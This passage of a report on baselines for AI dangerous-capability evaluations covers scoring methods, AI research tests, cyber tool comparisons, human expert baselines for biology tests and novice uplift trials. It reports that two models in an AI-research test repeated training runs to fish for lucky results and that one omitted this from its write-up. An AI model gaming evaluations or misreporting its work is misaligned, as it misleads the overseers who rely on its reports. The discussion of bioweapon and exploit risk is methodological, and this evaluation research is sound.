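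Later comparisons confirm that results depend on the metric. Li, You and colleagues (2026) tested 13 methods on 25 data sets in *A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models*. Correlations between predicted and measured raw activity levels exceeded 0.95 on most data sets and barely separated the methods, because most genes hardly respond to a perturbation. Small effects were the easiest to predict by that metric, but the hardest when the metric was based on changes from untreated cells. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found that model rankings flipped with the metric in a test on unfamiliar drugs.

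The choice of data also matters. Cole, Huizing and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction*, tested more than 600 models. On the older data set of gene pairs, they too saw little advantage over simple baselines. On a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, some foundation models clearly helped. The researchers work for GenBio AI, which develops such models, but the best single source of information was data on which genes and proteins interact, not the company's models of cell activity. To turn this information into predictions, they simply averaged the results for the most similar genes, and none of the more elaborate methods they tried did better with the same information. The best overall results came from combining several foundation models.

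Even a majority vote can score well on curated data. *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, by Sun, Zhu and Chen, tested one on questions such as whether a gene's activity goes up or down. Its accuracy was 0.62 to 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

Simple methods were still competitive in November 2026. In *The Delta Gap* (2026), a basic linear model beat every deep variant tested, and *How Far Can Linear Go?* (2026) presents a linear method that beat three deep models at predicting responses in new cell lines. A 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the question as open. The original result seems sound for the models, data and metrics it covered, but it doesn't support the broader claim that foundation models add nothing to this task.

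Dangerous capability evaluations could make both kinds of error raised in this dispute. A weak baseline made the models look capable when they had barely beaten a prediction of "no change", and a metric that rewarded predicting the average could hide real ability. *Toward trustworthy virtual cells* recommends testing against the strongest reasonable alternatives, but this is informative only if the metric scores good predictions higher than uninformative ones.

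### Scores between a baseline and a reference solution

Many tasks have no natural score of 0 or 100%. An evaluator can instead report how much of the distance between a baseline and a good solution the system covered:

normalised score = (system's score − baseline's score) ÷ (reference solution's score − baseline's score)

A result of 0 means performance was no better than the baseline, and 1 means it was as good as the reference. The chance-corrected score is the special case in which the baseline is guessing and the reference is a perfect result. *AmbiModBench* (2026), a gene-perturbation benchmark, uses the same rescaling to compare metrics with different units. The formula also works for error metrics, where lower is better, because both differences change sign.

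Cole and colleagues report that, in one cell line, predictions from the best single source covered 77% of the distance between the training average and the estimated limit set by experimental error. They could have reported a higher figure by starting from "no change", which ranked last across their experiments.

A weak baseline inflates the normalised score because the system gets credit for progress that anyone could have made by tuning the old method. Suppose the reference solution scores 60, and the old method scores 40 with default settings and 50 after tuning.

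| System's score | Normalised, untuned baseline (40) | Normalised, tuned baseline (50) |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 40% | −20% |
| 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 51.5 | 57.5% | 15% |
| 56 | 80% | 60% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The inflation is worst for weak systems. A system that only tunes the old method appears to have covered half the distance, and a system that scores 48 appears to have made real progress even though it does worse than the tuned method. The systems' ranking stays the same, so a leaderboard would not show the problem.

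A weak reference solution also inflates the score. Random variation becomes a serious problem when the baseline and the reference are close together. One point of luck shifts the score by 10 percentage points in the right-hand column, but would shift it by 50 if the reference scored only 52.

### AI research measured against a human method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI used a normalised score to test whether AI can do AI research. This ability matters to safety because systems that improve AI on their own could speed up the arrival of other dangerous capabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new technique for post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training on text. The reference was SDPO, a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.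 Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access, and started from what Epoch AI considered a strong existing baseline.

Sol recovered 15% of SDPO's gain, and Fable 5's technique did not improve on the baseline. On a generous reading, Sol recovered 35%, but its technique slowed training considerably. Comparing the methods after similar running times, and counting only the part of the technique that followed the rules, reduced the figure to 15%. In the table's example, an untuned baseline would have raised the results to 57.5% for Sol and 50% for Fable 5, and a reader might have concluded that both models were at least halfway to matching human researchers.

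Both models also exploited noise by repeating nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of a model in training). Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. This is the problem of reporting the best of many tries, but here the system under test chose which result to report. Owen and Bye excluded these gains. An evaluator who relied on the models' reports would have raised a false alarm about their research ability.

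Newer models were harder to test because their training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and Epoch AI attributes most of that score to memory. But none of the models that had already learned the method or were given the paper matched the original result, so carrying out a known idea was evidently difficult too.

SDPO is a published success, and many human projects with the same budget would presumably have produced nothing, so the 15% does not mean that Sol is 15% as good as a human researcher. The experiment also covers only one task and one human method. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably make such a discovery in mid-2026, but it would take more tasks to rule out that they sometimes could.

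Another test shows how tuning an inefficient baseline can be mistaken for research. The task was to train a small image-recognition model as fast as possible. According to *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 started from an earlier record-holding program that made 10.5 passes through the training data. Every run of both models cut this to between 9 and 9.75 passes, and most of their gains came from that change. The original program trained for slightly longer than it needed to, so the models had mainly finished tuning the baseline. That work is useful, but a simple search over the number of passes would have found the same saving. An evaluator who ran that search first would get a better measure of the models' ideas.

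### Security tools on the same targets

Attackers had automated tools long before language models. A vulnerability scanner checks a system for known weaknesses. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs to find ones that crash it. Public exploit databases collect attack code for known flaws. If a cyber evaluation leaves these tools out of its baseline, the result attributed to the AI system will include whatever the tools would have achieved without it.

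*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) compared an agent based on GPT-4 with ZAP, a web scanner, and Metasploit, a collection of ready-made attacks. The agent exploited 13 of 15 publicly known flaws (87%), while the two tools exploited none. But the agent had received a public description of each flaw, which the tools cannot read. Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one flaw (7%), reducing its lead over the tools from 13 flaws to one. Both comparisons are worth reporting, since the first is relevant to known flaws, whose public descriptions attackers can read, and the second to finding new ones.

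In 2024, an AI agent built by Google's Big Sleep team found an unknown memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program. The team then ran the fuzzer AFL for 150 hours of processor time and did not find the flaw. Google's regular fuzzing of SQLite had also missed it, partly because the usual setup left out the component that contained it. The result shows that existing tools had missed the flaw in practice, but it is weaker evidence that they would have missed it with a careful setup and a large budget.

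Whether 150 hours is a fair budget depends on what the agent cost. At an assumed price of 5 cents per processor-hour, 150 hours cost $7.50. If an agent's run costs $100, the fuzzer should get 2,000 hours. The evaluator should also set a common time limit, because an attacker with money may still have only a day before the target installs a fix. Setting up a fuzzer takes skilled work, and the evaluator should record those hours as well as the hours spent writing the agent's prompts and tools.

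*CyberGym* (2025) tests whether agents can reproduce 1,507 real flaws, all of which conventional tools called fuzzers had already found. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. The fuzzers found them over years and without help, whereas agents in the main version of the test get a description of each flaw. To compare the two, an evaluator would have to give a fuzzer and an agent the same old versions of the software, the same budget and no descriptions.

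The check for exploit databases is simpler. Before running the agent, the evaluator can search for public attack code for each flaw and try it on the target. A 100% score like Astra's on ExploitBench would be much weaker evidence of marginal risk if working code for most of the flaws were already public. The evaluator should report results separately for flaws with and without public code, and record the search date because new code keeps appearing.

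Comparisons should also account for false positives. Suppose a program has 50 real flaws. A scanner raises 1,000 alerts, 40 of them correct, and an AI agent files 50 reports, 30 of them correct. The scanner finds more flaws, but if each alert or report takes 15 minutes to check, the scanner requires more than six hours of checking per real flaw, compared with 25 minutes for the agent. A fairer comparison uses only the scanner's 50 highest-ranked alerts. If 10 of those are real, the agent leads 30 to 10. Checking time matters less when software can do the checking. For instance, a fuzzer saves the input that caused each crash, so anyone can run it again, although many crashes are useless to an attacker.

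Many agents now run scanners and fuzzers themselves, so their scores include the tools' contribution. The best baseline for such an agent is the same set of tools, run from a fixed script with the same budget. If the agent exploits 12 of 20 targets and the script exploits 9 of those 12, the agent has added three targets. A novice who couldn't have written the script may still gain all 12, but measuring that requires a trial with people.

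## Human non-experts and experts

Evaluators use a human reference score to judge whether a model answers questions about viruses better than a virologist or someone with no training. A scanner or a script can't provide that comparison. The reference score is the result people get on the same test, usually without AI help. The model is tested alone, whereas in an uplift trial some of the people work with it.

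Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers commonly consider a problem solved once an AI system working alone beats the human score. They describe misuse tests as tests of a person and an AI system working as a team, and argue that looking only at the AI would greatly underestimate the risk. Looking only at the AI can also overstate the risk if the person can't act on the model's correct answers.

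### How researchers build a human score

Wei and colleagues (2025) made recommendations for most of the steps below. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) draws on those recommendations in its reporting standard for chemical and biological tests.

Researchers first have to decide whom the human baseline should represent. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, recruited high-school students, current PhD students and IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. A model could score higher than one of these groups and lower than another. Wei and colleagues criticise developers who announce that a model scores "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. The word "expert" is nearly as vague in biology, where it could mean a plant geneticist or someone who grows influenza viruses professionally.

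Wei and colleagues recommend setting the number of participants with a power calculation, which works out how many people a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Suppose experts' scores have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 5 experts, the 95% margin of error on their average is about 19 points, so a model that beat their average by 10 points might not be better than experts in general. The margin falls to about 8 points with 15 experts and 4 with 50.

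*PICon* (2026), which tests whether AI systems playing a person keep their story consistent, recruited human participants in waves until their averages seemed stable. It stopped after five waves, at 63 people, because no wave had changed the averages significantly. However, each comparison was between everyone recruited so far and everyone recruited up to the previous wave, so the two groups mostly overlapped. In the last comparison, 53 of the 63 participants were in both groups, and the ten newcomers would have had to differ from them by more than two standard deviations, on average, to produce a significant result. It would be better to stop recruiting once the margin of error is small enough for the intended comparison.

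*PICon* also recruited its participants through snowball sampling, in which people bring in others they know. This is often the only practical way to find specialists, but acquaintances tend to have similar training. If all the experts on a virology test came from one laboratory, their score would mostly reflect what that laboratory works on.

Pay affects how hard people try. Participants in *AwarenessBench* received $70 if their answers passed quality checks. The test could take up to five hours, which works out to $14 an hour for those who used all of it. A flat payment gives people a reason to finish, but little reason to keep working on a hard question. Wei and colleagues recommend incentives that reward good performance. If people score too low because they lacked time, help or motivation, the model looks more dangerous than it is, as McCaslin and colleagues note.

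The time and tools people are given should match the claim the baseline is meant to support. Wei and colleagues advise giving people enough time and, where possible, conditions similar to those of a real attacker. *AwarenessBench* allowed calculators and translation software but banned search engines and chatbots. That is reasonable for a test of unaided thinking, but on a test about weapons it would make the human baseline too low, because any attacker can use a search engine.

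People and models should also be tested under the same conditions, and often they aren't. In *TASTE*, an Anthropic test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, the human researchers could discuss and revise their judgements, but the models could not. The researchers' agreement with each other exceeded chance only after that discussion. The finding that models did worse than humans is therefore partly a comparison of a group with an individual.

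Finally, researchers have to decide which questions each person answers. Models can answer thousands in an afternoon, but people get tired and experts are expensive, so researchers often shorten the test for humans or give each person a subset. Wei and colleagues warn that shortening the test may make human scores less comparable with the model's, and that a test designed for models may need a new interface before people can take it properly.

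### How much the testing conditions matter

Few researchers report these details, at least for tests that ask questions about images. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 101 reports that introduced such tests. It found a human baseline in 49, but 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. Only one report gave a time limit for participants, and only one gave the screen resolution. The paper adds that the original studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell.

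To see how much the missing details could matter, they ran an experiment with 153 participants and 960 questions from ten of these tests. They reduced each question to two options, so the chance level was 50%. The image stayed up for 80 milliseconds in some trials and for as long as the participant liked in others. The question appeared either before the image or only after it.

| Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy |
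|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
| As long as the person liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| As long as the person liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 14 points overall and 24 on one of the ten tests. Correcting for chance nearly doubles the human score, from 0.34 to 0.62. Of the 20 models tested on the same questions, 13 beat people who saw the image briefly before getting the question, but only 6 beat people who knew the question and could take their time.

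Few evaluators would choose a condition as extreme as an 80-millisecond glimpse for a human baseline, and the two conditions with unlimited viewing differ by only about 5 points. But sensible procedures can also produce widely different results. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in Kang and colleagues' study scored 60.6% even in the best condition. The two figures cover somewhat different sets of questions, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points. The lower score is probably due to the display, which showed images at a fixed size that made the details too small to see.

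The answer format also had a large effect. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five options on 192 questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. They recommend giving people and models the same questions, options and scoring, and letting people read the question before viewing the image at their own pace. They call the result a standardised reference and warn against treating it as the limit of what people can do.

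### Experts who answered only their own questions

The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test shows how the assignment of questions complicates a comparison between models and people. The published test has 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens that could be used as weapons. Reflection ran it on Beam and 12 other open models. Beam scored highest, at 61%, and the lowest score was 48.3%, which is still above the human reference of 31%.

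SecureBio reported 31% as a figure that exceeds the median score of expert biologists, so the true median is lower and the models lead it by more than they lead 31%. Each expert answered only a subset of questions matched to their specialty, while the models answered all 100. Reflection lists this mismatch among the test's limitations, but its description of the expert reference omits how many experts took part, how long they had and what tools they could use.

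Matching experts to questions in their own specialty gives them higher scores than they would get on the whole test. Suppose the test covers five specialties with 20 questions each, and a typical expert gets 31% right in their own specialty and 10% in the other four. That expert would score about 14% overall. Beam would then lead by 47 points instead of the 30 that Reflection reports. If the question is whether a model knows more than any one biologist, matching biases the comparison against the model.

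The matched score is a fairer reference for a team. A state weapons programme could hire a specialist for each part of the work and give each one the questions in their field. If typical specialists score no more than 31% in their own fields, a team of them would score about the same, provided they don't help each other. The models still score much higher than such a team would.

The comparison could also be biased in the models' favour if the questions the experts answered were harder than the rest. Suppose the experts answered only half the test, and Beam scored 40% on that half and 82% on the other. Beam would score 61% overall but lead the experts by only 9 points on the questions they answered. If the experts had the easier half, Beam's lead would be larger than 30 points. The lowest-scoring model scored 48.3% overall, so to do no better than the experts' 31% on their half, it would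 need about 66% on the other. That is possible for one model but unlikely for all 13, so the models probably did beat the typical specialist.

An evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring the model separately on the questions each expert answered and counting how many experts it beats. This requires a record of who answered which questions, but no new data from people.

Reflection's four tests of biological knowledge also use different kinds of human reference, so Beam's leads aren't directly comparable.

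| Test | Human reference | What the reference is | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% | Above the median expert, on matched questions | 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% | Above the median expert, on matched questions | 48.5% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (text only) | 21.1% | Experts' accuracy | 52% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% | Above the mean for PhD biologists | 37.9% |

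Mean and median scores can differ widely on hard tests. If nine biologists score 5% and one scores 95%, the mean is 14% and the median is 5%. A model that scores 37.9% would be well above the mean and beat nine of the ten biologists, but it would be far behind the tenth, whom an attacker would most want to recruit.

### The average person or the best of several

Some evaluators use the best human result as the baseline. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models design AI experiments and interpret the results. They recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, with at least two on each, and compared models with the best human attempt on each task. Each expert first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. Experts and models got up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics chip, and a separate AI agent wrote the code for both. The experts could not use AI to design experiments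 or interpret results.

A model's "compute multiplier" is the computing time the best expert needed to reach a score, divided by the time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result compares the average of the model's runs, normally six per task, with only the best human attempt, so the multiplier would have been higher against an average expert.

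The best human score tends to rise with the number of people tested, just as the best score across prompts tends to rise with the number of prompts. The table shows the expected best score for groups of different sizes, assuming individual scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points.

| People tested | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
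| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 63% |
| 24 | 69% |

If each of the 24 experts took one task, the baseline in *TasteVal* is usually the best score among about three experts. That is a demanding standard, though much less demanding than the best of 24. It also depends heavily on luck, since in the table's example the best score would typically vary by about 11 points from one group of three people to the next.

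An attempt by an expert cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while one by Opus 5.5 cost $282. A comparison at equal cost could therefore set one expert attempt against the best of about 32 attempts by the model.

Jaffe and Sherburn also ran a harder version of four tasks, in which the models received no scores while they worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier on those tasks fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had done only the version with scores and would presumably have done worse without scores, so the 0.54 understates how the model compares with experts under the same conditions.

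*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of a US high-school degree. People and systems would get the same instructions, answer format and tools. The evaluator would report the percentage of people the system beats on each of ten mental abilities, such as memory and reasoning.

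Burnell and colleagues use the median and the 99th percentile as reference points. They considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but rejected this because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. Unlike a maximum, a percentile also doesn't tend to rise when researchers test more people. Estimating the 99th percentile still takes a large sample, because only about one person in 100 scores above it.

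This design suits broad mental abilities better than specialised knowledge. The United States has roughly 200,000 people with a biology PhD in a population of about 300 million, so a representative sample of 1,000 would contain fewer than one on average. Most of the sample would guess on a virology test, and the person at the 99th percentile might have taken only a few biology courses, so a model could beat 99% of adults and still know much less than a working virologist.

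For a dangerous capability claim, the median expert is a reasonable default when experts are scarce, because one exceptional or careless participant barely affects the median. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* uses this baseline. The best expert is the better comparison if a developer wants to show that a model can do something no available person could. In a rule-out evaluation, however, such a high bar makes it more likely that a dangerous capability will be missed.

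### Whether novices or experts matter more for misuse

Evaluators disagree about which people to worry about. According to McCaslin and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both count helping a malicious novice develop biological or chemical weapons as a high risk. Some biosecurity researchers think focusing on novices is a mistake.

The argument for focusing on novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill millions of people if they could. There would be 300 such people among 300 million Americans, but the expected number among 200,000 biology PhDs is 0.2. Experts are also a smaller source of new risk than their number suggests, because AI changes little for those who already know how to make dangerous viruses or have access to the right laboratories.

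The other side argues that experts gain first because they know what to ask, notice wrong answers and can carry out the steps a model describes. On this view, models will help people with partial training long before they can take a beginner through a complex laboratory procedure. A developer who waits for novices to succeed could therefore keep releasing more capable models after the danger has begun.

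This side also cites past cases. People with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin gas in 1995, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. Two cases are weak evidence, and past attackers may have been experts because nobody else could try. If AI removes that obstacle, future attackers may have less expertise. But Aum failed to cause mass casualties with biological weapons even though it had trained people, which suggests that trained people can lack particular skills or knowledge that a model might supply.

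The one-in-a-million argument also assumes that the desire to kill is equally common in every profession and that people stay in the group where they started. A committed organization can recruit experts, as Aum did, and a committed individual can get a degree. But at a ratio of 300 to 0.2, experts would still need to be over 1,500 times as likely to succeed to pose the greater risk.

They may well be, at least at first. The table combines the 300 novices and 0.2 experts from the argument with invented success rates, at one attempt per person.

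| | Novice success rate | Expert success rate | Expected successes by novices | Expected successes by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1% | 0.0003 | 0.002 |
| Weaker model | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Stronger model | 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 0.3 | 0.04 |

With the weaker model, most of the added risk comes from experts, even though their success rate rose only fivefold while the novices' rose tenfold. With the stronger model, most of it comes from novices. On these assumptions, each side is right about a different stage, since experts give the earlier warning and novices account for most of the eventual danger. With other success rates, novices could account for most of the added risk from the beginning, and nobody has measured the real rates.

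A little direct evidence suggests that experts gain more from AI. In a 2024 OpenAI trial, experts with GPT-4 improved by 0.88 points on a ten-point accuracy scale and students by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. The group of greatest concern may be people in between, such as those with a bachelor's degree in biology who use AI well. They far outnumber PhDs and need less help than complete beginners.

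The dispute affects how evaluators should read a comparison with experts. A model that scores lower than an expert overall can still help that expert in areas they know less well. Suppose a specialist scores 70% on questions in their own field and 5% in a neighbouring one, while a model scores 35% in both. The specialist's average is slightly higher, at 37.5% to 35%, so a developer might wrongly conclude that the model has nothing to offer an expert. Using the model only for the neighbouring field could raise the specialist's average to 52.5%.

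Novices are also easier to study, which may partly explain why more trials involve them. Researchers can define them with a simple rule, such as a limit on laboratory experience, and expect two randomly chosen groups to be similar. Experts differ much more from each other. A postdoctoral researcher with three years of experience and a professor with twenty are both experts, and in a small trial the difference between them could obscure the effect of the AI system.

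One solution is a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with only the internet and a similar one with the model as well. Half start with the model. Suppose experts' underlying skill has a standard deviation of 20 points, and chance variation in each result has a standard deviation of 10. With 20 experts split into two groups, the standard error of the difference in mean scores is 10 points. If all 20 do both tasks, it is about 3. Splitting 100 experts into two groups would reduce it to 4.5, but few studies can recruit that many. The crossover works only if the two tasks are equally hard and experts learn nothing from the first that helps with the second.

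## Internet search without a language model

Most uplift trials use an internet-only control arm, whose participants may search the web but may not use language models. The strength of this baseline depends on the task. A novice who needs to learn a manual skill can find a good video in minutes, while a novice answering a question that specialists designed to be hard to look up may search for hours and find nothing. Two trials published in February 2026 compared largely the same AI models with this kind of control arm. One found a large uplift on computer-based tasks, and the other found no clear effect in a laboratory.

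### What the control arm may use

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) lists what the internet-only arm of a laboratory trial could use. The researchers ran the trial for Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology. They gave participants laptops and phones to work on, and blocked AI tools on both the devices and the network.

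| Resource | Internet-only arm |
|---|---|
| Search engines, videos, online textbooks, research databases | Allowed |
| Question-and-answer sites, forums, social media | Reading only |
| Email, messaging apps, chatrooms | Blocked |
| Chatbots and AI summaries in search results | Blocked |

The AI arm had the same web access under the same restrictions, plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off.

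Hong and colleagues banned posting and messaging because they wanted to model a novice working without help from other people. The ban applies to both arms, but it can still affect the result. If a patient stranger on a forum would have given the same answer as the chatbot, the chatbot's measured benefit includes help that was already available. Counting that help is reasonable for a lone attacker who is afraid to ask anyone, but less reasonable for a group with a friendly biologist among its contacts.

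Other trials have defined the control condition differently. In a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the control arm had the internet and some expert advice, because specialists helped participants in either arm who got stuck.

### Whether a web without AI is still a real alternative

Search engines now often put an AI summary above the results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had control participants use Google's "Web" tab to avoid these summaries. An ordinary user would have to deliberately choose to search this way. Even then, they would find some pages that people had written with a chatbot.

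Few real attackers would therefore be choosing between a new model and a web without AI. An internet-only arm is still useful for measuring how much language models as a whole have added to the web, but it doesn't measure the effect of one new model. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time with the web alone, 15% with last year's chatbot and 17% with a new one. Language models as a whole have added 12 percentage points, and the new model accounts for 2 of them. A government planning its biological defences needs the first figure, while a company deciding whether to release the new model also needs the second.

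The Active Site trial can't isolate the effect of one model. Participants in the AI arm could switch between three companies' systems, and they gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 partway through. There were four frontier model launches during the trial, according to a co-author's reflections published by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. The co-author argues that one lasting benefit of the trial is a measured baseline for novice ability, which had been a major point of disagreement. Later trials could reuse that baseline, provided they recruit similar people and apply the same rules about web use.

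### Control participants who use AI anyway

One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected much more cheating than in a drug trial, because anyone can open a chatbot, while patients in a drug trial's control group usually can't get the drug. Paskov and colleagues use "contamination" for control participants using AI, and "spillover" for control participants picking up ideas from people in the AI group.

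If some control participants use AI, this contamination raises the control arm's success rate and shrinks the measured uplift. Suppose AI raises success from 5% to 17%, and a quarter of the control arm secretly uses it with the same benefit. The control arm's success rate rises to 8%, so the measured difference falls from 12 percentage points to 9. The risk ratio falls proportionally more, from 3.4 to 2.1.

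Active Site asked its 76 control participants whether they had used AI during the study. Sixty-five said never, two said once, two said occasionally, and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four who reported using AI did not change any of the conclusions. Even if the seven who gave no answer had all used AI as effectively as the AI arm, this would have hidden only about 14% of the true difference. Some participants may have lied, and Active Site could not monitor what they did at home.

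Zhang and colleagues logged AI use on their own platform but could not rule out use elsewhere. They argue that most participants on the written tasks had little reason to cheat, because they earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. But this pay structure also gave them little reason to persist with a tedious search. If participants in the control arm gave up sooner than a motivated attacker would, the trial overstates the uplift.

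Researchers can reduce contamination by putting the two arms in separate rooms, supplying restricted laptops and monitoring their use. Some of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees also suggested an amnesty at the end, when participants can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers can then exclude those participants' data, but they should also report the result with everyone included, because people who cheat may differ from those who don't.

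Participants in an internet-only arm can also find the test itself online, unless its questions are private. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants came across questions from two public tests that had been posted in full. The researchers stopped collecting data early for one test and told participants not to look at the answers to the other.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Active Site recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory skills. Most were undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models, and then the researchers randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet-only arm. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, using harmless materials, and had to find their own instructions. The scientists who assessed the results did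 not know which arm a sample came from.

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Together they model the work of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet-only arm (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). Two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18, so the trial provides almost no evidence that AI made people worse at the tasks.

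The AI arm did better on four of the five individual tasks:

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Molecular cloning | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 |
| Virus production | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 |
| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 |
| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79** |

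None of these differences was statistically significant. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and people in the AI arm also succeeded at it about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended almost every session, 79.7% of the AI arm succeeded at cell culture, compared with 62.5% of the internet-only arm (p = 0.025). This result is suggestive, but the researchers tested four tasks without correcting for multiple comparisons, and chance alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 10% of the time.

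The AI arm led on most tasks but trailed on the main outcome because of molecular cloning. Fourteen people in the AI arm succeeded at virus production, compared with nine in the control arm. But only four of the 14 also succeeded at cloning, compared with five of the nine. The models often gave wrong answers to the detailed design questions that cloning involved. Participants with AI were quicker to request their first materials, but not to request the right ones.

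Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in a Bayesian statistical model, which gives its results as probabilities. The model allows for differences in skill between participants and assumes that AI's effects on the five tasks are related, so tasks with many successes help to estimate the effect on tasks with few. It estimates that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42 (95% range 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. For completing all three core tasks, the model estimates a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79.

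The 1.42 is probably the better guide to AI's average effect, because it uses far more data than nine successes. But Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that the effects are related. If AI helps people grow cells and misleads them about cloning, an average over the two doesn't describe either. A finer analysis supports a modest benefit. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the AI arm had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

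### How a wrong forecast cost the trial its power

To choose the number of participants, the researchers assumed that 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm would complete all three core tasks. About 75 people per arm would then give a 90% chance of detecting that difference with a one-sided test, which checks only for a benefit from AI.

The forecast for cell culture was 53%, close to the actual 55% in the control arm. The forecasts for cloning and virus production were too high, at 58.5% against an actual 18% and 42% against an actual 12%. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of prediction. The forecasts averaged 12% without AI and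 27% with it.

The table applies the planners' test to the different success rates. The last row uses the relative improvement they had hoped for but starts from the actual control rate.

| Basis | Without AI | With AI | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planners' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| Outside forecasts | 12.0% | 27.0% | 118 |
| Actual control rate, planned risk ratio | 6.6% | 14.1% | about 275 |

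Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, an odds ratio of 2, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the difference. To detect it reliably, the trial would have needed nearly four times as many people.

The Active Site study could still detect very large effects. A fivefold increase, from 6.6% to 33%, would have produced a significant result more than 99% of the time. The confidence interval for the main outcome also lies below 2.8, the highest ratio at which Anthropic had judged risk acceptable in its weapons-planning trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends using an equivalence test for this kind of question, which checks whether the effect falls within limits set in advance. Such a test would have given policymakers a more useful result than "no significant difference", although there are no agreed limits for laboratory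 work.

A larger pilot study would have given a better forecast, and an easier main outcome would have needed fewer people. METR puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, so an error of this size is expensive to correct. The co-author writes that most of the cost is fixed and that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. But extra models don't solve the problem of a rare outcome, because each new arm needs enough people of its own.

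### Novices on written and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology tasks done at a computer. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions. They alternated between working with AI and with only the internet, so each person served as their own comparison. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and most did a single long task.

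After adjusting for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The abstract describes novices with AI as "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but the results section gives 4.16 as an odds ratio. At a starting accuracy of 5%, that odds ratio corresponds to about 3.6 times the accuracy, with an interval of roughly 2.4 to 5.3.

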